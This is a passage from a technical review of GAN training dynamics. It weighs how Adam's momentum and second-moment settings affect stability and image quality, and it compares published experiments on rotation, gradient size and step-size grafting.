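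### Comparing the scores with K

Feng and colleagues explain both effects through K, which falls when β falls or ρ rises. But K varies very little across the seven values of β, from −16 to −18.7. Across the four values of ρ, it varies from −18 to −0.9 when β is 0, and from −18.5 to −1.3 when β is −0.3.

For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0 to 0.5 changed K by 2 and lowered the Inception Score by 2.9 points. Lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.3 changed K by about 17 but lowered the score by only 0.8 points. If both drops came from the change in K, the change in ρ should have had a much larger effect than the change in β. So β probably affects the score mainly through something other than K.

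One possible explanation is r, which sets how strongly old gradients push a rotating pair outward. r triples as β rises from 0 to 0.5, and mini-batch noise may make it matter far from the equilibrium as well as near it. If noise makes up most of v, it acts much as ε does near an equilibrium, and the coefficient of the correction would move from K towards r. The scores level off below β = 0, which also fits a game with both rotating pairs and sharp, uncoupled directions, where the best β for stability can be close to 0.

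### Earlier experiments with momentum

Feng, Fujii and colleagues tested their 2025 theory on the same kind of Wasserstein GAN, using a ResNet and CIFAR-10. Their theory covers heavy-ball momentum, but they trained the GANs with Adam and varied β. They used a batch size of 64 and a step size that fell linearly from 2×10⁻⁴. They updated both networks once per iteration, whereas the original recipe updates the generator once for every five discriminator steps.

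With alternating updates, a smaller β gave smaller average squared gradients, a lower FID and a higher Inception Score. Of two runs that differed only in the order of updates, the alternating run did better on all three measures. To first order in h, K is the same for both orders, so this difference further suggests that K does not explain everything.

The experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used the original GAN with fully connected networks and a step size of 0.001. The values of β were 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0, −0.3 and −0.5, and the average squared gradient again fell as β decreased. At β = −0.5, it was lower for alternating updates than for simultaneous ones. Some of the simultaneous runs failed to produce recognisable digits.

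The 2019 experiments by Gidel and colleagues are closer to a zero-sum game because they use the original "saturating" loss, in which the generator minimizes the same function that the discriminator maximizes. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), alternating updates to the two networks. They fixed the generator's momentum at 0.5 and its step size at 10⁻⁴, and varied the discriminator's momentum and step size. Negative momentum in the discriminator generally gave better samples and higher Inception Scores.

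Gidel and colleagues also ran a smaller test on data from eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. GANs often reproduce only some of the clusters, a failure called mode collapse. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and were trained for 100,000 iterations of stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. The generator had no momentum, and the discriminator had momentum of −0.5, 0 or 0.5. Momentum of −0.5 gave considerably better results than the other two values.

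Their explanation is that negative momentum slows the discriminator, which lets more useful gradient reach the generator. This mechanism differs from a reduced rotation or a smaller K. In the heavy-ball form, the effective step for steady gradients is h/(1−β), which is 0.0067 at β = −0.5 and 0.02 at β = 0.5 in the eight-cluster test. Changing the discriminator's momentum therefore also changed its effective step size threefold, which makes the two effects hard to separate. This is less of a problem for the CIFAR-10 grid, which also varied the discriminator's step size.

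### Noise, step size and the number of runs

Feng and colleagues do not state how many training runs produced each of the 2026 scores or what the ± ranges measure. Researchers often compute such ranges by splitting one trained generator's images into groups, which leaves out the variation between training runs. GAN runs that differ only in their random seed can give quite different results. The large, consistent drop between β = 0 and β = 0.5 would probably appear again if the experiments were repeated, but the differences among the negative β values might not.

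The comparison with minimisation also lacks a matched experiment. Feng and colleagues compare their GANs with theory for minimisation and, in a separate stability test, with Adam on x² + y² using exact gradients. Cattaneo and Shigida found that with small batches, a smaller β and a larger ρ strengthen Adam's gradient penalty in minimisation too. Since the GAN runs used batches of 64, the same settings might also have performed best in minimisation.

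Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The first would train the same discriminator to tell real images from a fixed set of generated ones, with the same batch size and the same values of β and ρ. This is ordinary minimisation, so if a small β still worked better, that would be evidence against the game as the cause. The second would repeat the GAN runs with much larger batches. The advantage of a small β should fade if noise causes it and persist if the game causes it.

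The experiments also used the same step size h for every β. The theory near an equilibrium implies that a larger β needs a smaller h when a strongly rotating pair limits h, so the poor scores at β = 0.5 may come from too large a step. That would support the claim about stability, but a GAN with β = 0.5 and a well-chosen step size might still match one with β = 0. Tuning h separately for each β would show whether a smaller β gives better images or only makes training less sensitive to h.

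### Gradient size and image quality

Feng and colleagues found that runs with smaller gradients usually had better Inception Scores, and they compare this with the view that flatter solutions generalise better in minimisation. But better images could also cause smaller gradients. Qin and colleagues saw large generator gradients when the generated samples were poor, because the discriminator could then separate them perfectly from the data and its decision boundary became very sharp. A run that learns to make good images early will therefore spend more of its time with small gradients, which lowers its average over the whole run even if its final gradients are the same as those of other runs.

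Unstable training could also produce both large gradients and poor images, without either causing the other. The gradient norm also depends partly on how a network is scaled. In a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes the gradients but not the output.

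Changing the gradients directly is a better test than observing them. Qin and colleagues did this by changing the discriminator's update to include a penalty on the squared gradient of the generator's loss, which pushed the discriminator to keep that gradient small. A negative K gives Adam a very similar term with the same sign. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the numerical error of each step and narrowed the performance gap between the simplest solver and a second-order one. On a small mixture of Gaussians, the gradients grew large without the penalty and the solvers became inaccurate. So reducing the opponent's gradient can help a GAN, at least without Adam. However, Rosca and colleagues' results suggest that stronger penalties do not always help.

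Other evidence shows that a GAN can produce good images while its gradients are still large. In *Dissecting adaptive methods in GANs*, Jelassi, Dobre and colleagues (2022) trained DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, on CIFAR-10 with Adam for 100 epochs, varying the ratio of the discriminator's step size to the generator's. The best models used ratios between 0.1 and 1 and did not converge. In a good run, the gradients stayed about as large as they had been at the start of training. Higher ratios brought the players closer to an equilibrium, with smaller gradients, but gave worse images.

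The link between gradient size and image quality therefore depends on which setting changes. It held when Feng and colleagues varied β and ρ, but reversed when Jelassi and colleagues varied the ratio of the step sizes. The gradient norm is useful for testing a theory about gradients, but it can't replace a measure of image quality.

A player's own curvature may also be linked to image quality. *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* (2020) tracked the largest eigenvalues of each network's own matrix of second derivatives on four sets of small images, including MNIST. The two networks' eigenvalues rose and fell together, and the Inception Score tended to rise as they fell. A setting of β that kept training in regions of lower curvature could therefore both improve images and reduce gradients.

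### Are real GANs interaction-dominated?

The argument about gradient size applies only where the coupling between the networks outweighs their own curvature. Feng and colleagues do not report the Jacobian's eigenvalues for the GANs they trained, relying instead on earlier work that attributes unstable training to eigenvalues with large imaginary parts.

Qin and colleagues argue that a GAN's training dynamics cannot be pure rotation, because the discriminator's loss on real images does not depend on the generator and generally has curvature. We should therefore expect some pull, but we can't tell from this how strong it is compared with the rotation.

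Berard, Gidel and colleagues looked for rotation in trained GANs in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They drew a straight line through parameter space from a point early in training to one late in training and measured the angle between this line and the players' combined gradient. The gradient lies along the line if the equilibrium only attracts, and at right angles to it if the motion is only rotation. They tested one GAN with the non-saturating loss and one with the gradient penalty, and found significant rotation around the points where training settled for both on all three datasets: a mixture of Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

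Berard and colleagues found that these points were stable for the pair of networks but were saddle points of the generator's loss. They were therefore not local Nash equilibria, because the generator could have lowered its loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. Similarly, a ball at the centre of a saddle rolls off if the saddle is still, but a fast enough rotation can hold it in place.

The formula for the step-size limit still holds, since it needs only eigenvalues with a positive pull a. But the theory of Feng and colleagues also assumes that neither player's own curvature pushes it away from the stationary point. The generator in these GANs breaks that assumption in some directions, while its interaction with the discriminator keeps the pair stable.

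The angle shows that rotation exists along one line, but it doesn't give a and b for each eigenvalue. Computing them is practical only for very small networks. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) reports a full spectrum for a GAN with 723 parameters, trained on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. At the end of training, many of its eigenvalues were close to real and some were close to imaginary. Many of the eigenvectors lay mostly within one player's parameters. The work concludes that GANs, despite their name, are not purely adversarial.

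This spectrum meets some of the theory's conditions but not others. Feng and colleagues' 2026 theorem about local convergence requires at least one eigenvalue with b above a, and the small GAN has several. The 2025 theory assumes that b exceeds a for every eigenvalue, which is false here. The claim about β also requires that a strongly rotating eigenvalue limit the step size, but in this GAN a real eigenvalue that belongs almost entirely to one network could limit it instead.

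*Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) follows what appears to be the same small GAN, so the two sources should probably count as one measurement. During training, the eigenvalues grew in magnitude and their mix of real and imaginary parts spread out. A GAN might therefore be interaction-dominated only at some stages, and a β that suits the start of training may not suit the end.

*Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) reduces the dimension of the problem, then estimates eigenvalues for the joint motion of the two networks and reports the largest magnitude. Combined with a measure of fast oscillation, this magnitude helps classify training as marginally stable or unstable. But checking whether b > a requires knowing how much of the motion is pull and how much is rotation, which cannot be determined from the magnitude alone.

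The local analysis in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) needs only the sign of a. If a is positive for every eigenvalue, training converges near the equilibrium for a small enough step size. The largest stable step size also depends on b, because rotation lowers it. A GAN can therefore meet this condition and still diverge at the step size used in practice, so the ratio of b to a would be worth measuring in larger networks.

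### Momentum settings in practice

GAN practitioners moved towards small β well before theorists did. In 2015, DCGAN used β = 0.5 instead of Adam's default of 0.9. Gidel and colleagues point out that by 2019 some of the most successful designs, including both Wasserstein GANs, used no momentum, although similar architectures outside GANs would normally need high momentum.

Jelassi and colleagues report that by 2022, β close to 0 had proved best for many popular architectures, and cite the image generators BigGAN and StyleGAN2. They therefore used β = 0 in all their own experiments. The preference for small β came from trial and error across many architectures, so it is useful evidence that positive momentum tends to hurt GANs. Like the experiments by Feng and colleagues, however, it doesn't separate the effect of the game from that of small batches.

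Feng and colleagues' scores are consistent with this habit. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0 gives most of the improvement, and any further gain from a negative β is small and uncertain. Negative values are also inconvenient, because the Adam optimiser in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, rejects them. Feng, Fujii and colleagues wrote a version of Adam that accepts them.

Practice gives less support to the theory's preference for a larger ρ. Jelassi and colleagues describe 0.9 as a value that works in most settings, well below Kingma and Ba's default of 0.999. Feng and colleagues' separate runs for ρ stop at 0.9, where v averages over only about ten steps. These runs show that values below 0.9 are worse, but they don't test whether 0.99 or 0.999 would be better. In the game xy, a large ρ brought the players inward faster but left them on a wider cycle, so an intermediate value may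 be best.

Practitioners also often give the two networks different step sizes, which the 2026 theory does not allow for.

### Step length and direction

Jelassi and colleagues asked the more basic question of why Adam trains GANs so much better than plain stochastic GDA. They used a technique called grafting to separate the length of Adam's updates from their direction. At every step, they computed both the Adam update and the plain gradient, then moved in the direction of the gradient by the length of the Adam update. They also tried Adam's direction with the length of the plain update.

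The first experiments used a ResNet Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 with five random seeds, 45,000 steps and a separate step-size search for each optimiser. Updates with the length of Adam's step and the direction of the gradient did as well as Adam. The reverse combination, with the gradient's length and Adam's direction, diverged almost at once. Plain stochastic GDA ended with an FID about four times as high as Adam's.

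They then replaced Adam's update length with a constant, so that only the gradient's direction mattered. This method, normalised GDA, also recovered Adam's performance on the Wasserstein GAN, with an FID two to three points lower than the grafted version's. Adam's update length had stayed nearly constant during these runs, which may be why a constant worked. On StyleGAN2, trained on faces and churches with three seeds, the grafted method again matched Adam but normalised GDA did not. Adam's update length varied a good deal over time in the StyleGAN2 runs.

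Jelassi and colleagues attribute the advantage to the relative speed of the two players. They analyse a small GAN whose data consist of two correlated patterns. With plain stochastic GDA, the discriminator learns one pattern while the generator hardly moves. By the time the generator receives a strong gradient, the discriminator has settled on the average of the two patterns, and the generator learns that average. With normalised steps, the generator moves as fast as the discriminator and can copy each pattern soon after the discriminator learns it. They prove that the normalised method learns both patterns in this setting. Plain GDA learns only the average or neither pattern, whatever its step sizes.

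This explanation does not involve rotation or cover the effect of β, which Jelassi and colleagues kept at 0. GANs can also be trained well without Adam. Qin and colleagues trained competitive GANs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a higher-order solver and their gradient penalty, and Rosca and colleagues matched Adam's peak Inception Score by cancelling the interaction terms in plain gradient steps. An adaptive step length seems to be one of several ways to keep GAN training stable.

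The grafting results do bear on ρ, since normalised GDA keeps no memory of past squared gradients. In a game with one number per player, such as xy, the grafted method is Adam with β = 0, so it keeps the lag in v that pulls the players inward. Normalised GDA has no such lag, and its orbit on xy grows. Yet normalised GDA did as well as Adam on the Wasserstein GAN, on the two datasets where Feng and colleagues found that shortening the memory of v made images worse.

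The difference may lie in how the two methods divide the gradient. Normalised GDA divides the gradient of a whole layer or network by one number, which preserves its direction within that layer or network. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its own denominator. At ρ = 0.3, the current squared gradient has a weight of 70 per cent in v, so each parameter's step depends mostly on the sign of one noisy gradient. If the noise is skewed, the average of those signs can point in a different direction from the true gradient. A larger ρ would then help by smoothing the denominators, as it would in minimisation, where there is no opponent. Running the grafted method at several values of ρ would test this, because it uses v only to set the length of the step.
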